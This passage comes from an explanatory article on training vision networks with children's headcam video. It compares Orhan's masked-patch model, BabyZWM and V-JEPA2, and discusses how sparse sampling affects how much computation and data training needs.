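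Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to how rarely the speech around a child describes what the child is seeing. On their scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that words and pictures match closely, the children's video scored 0.012 and the captioned pictures 0.916. An earlier network had learned to connect some words with objects from 61 hours of one child's video, but they consider it unclear how general that learning was. Their result is evidence of a problem with learning words and provides little evidence about whether the video contains enough information for learning to see.

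### Does sparseness reduce data or computation?

Selective sampling reduces the computation for each training example. Orhan's main network processes only the 20% of patches that remain visible, which cuts its work about fivefold. The program hides patches at random, so it doesn't have to examine the picture first to choose them. SAYCam's cameras record 30 frames per second, so using one frame per second reduces the work another 30-fold. In a single pass, the network processes about one in 150 of the recorded patches.

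How many video frames training can safely skip depends on what the network has to learn. Orhan's network learned to recognize objects from still frames, but BabyZWM learns from movements that take less than half a second, so one frame per second would be useless for training it.

The evidence that sparseness reduces the amount of data needed is weaker. Training uses the hidden patches as the right answers, so they still have to be recorded. But Aw and colleagues found that which patches are hidden affects how much the network learns from the same video. Their standard method shows all of the first frame and 10% of the second. When they showed 55% of each frame instead, the network received the same number of patches but did substantially worse.

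The standard method works better because the first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second frame mainly have to indicate what moved. Showing 10% of the second frame's patches removed 90% of the prediction error. The model learns more from each hour of video this way, although the experiment doesn't measure how many hours that saves.

A system might also need less data if it learned only a few useful features. LeCun favours systems that predict abstract features instead of pixels. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports his argument that a network trained to predict every pixel of a moving camera's next view produces only a blurry average. Aw and colleagues acknowledge that BabyZWM's predictions also blur when the future is uncertain.

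Even so, BabyZWM, which predicts pixels, did better when trained on children's video than V-JEPA2, which predicts features. After that training, BabyZWM scored nearly 100% on most tests of simple physics, while V-JEPA2 did so only after its usual training. Switching to children's video also made V-JEPA2 10.4% worse at predicting responses in higher visual areas of the brain, compared with about 2% for BabyZWM's design. Predicting features instead of pixels did not reduce the data needed here, but the two systems differ in other ways, so this doesn't rule out LeCun's approach.
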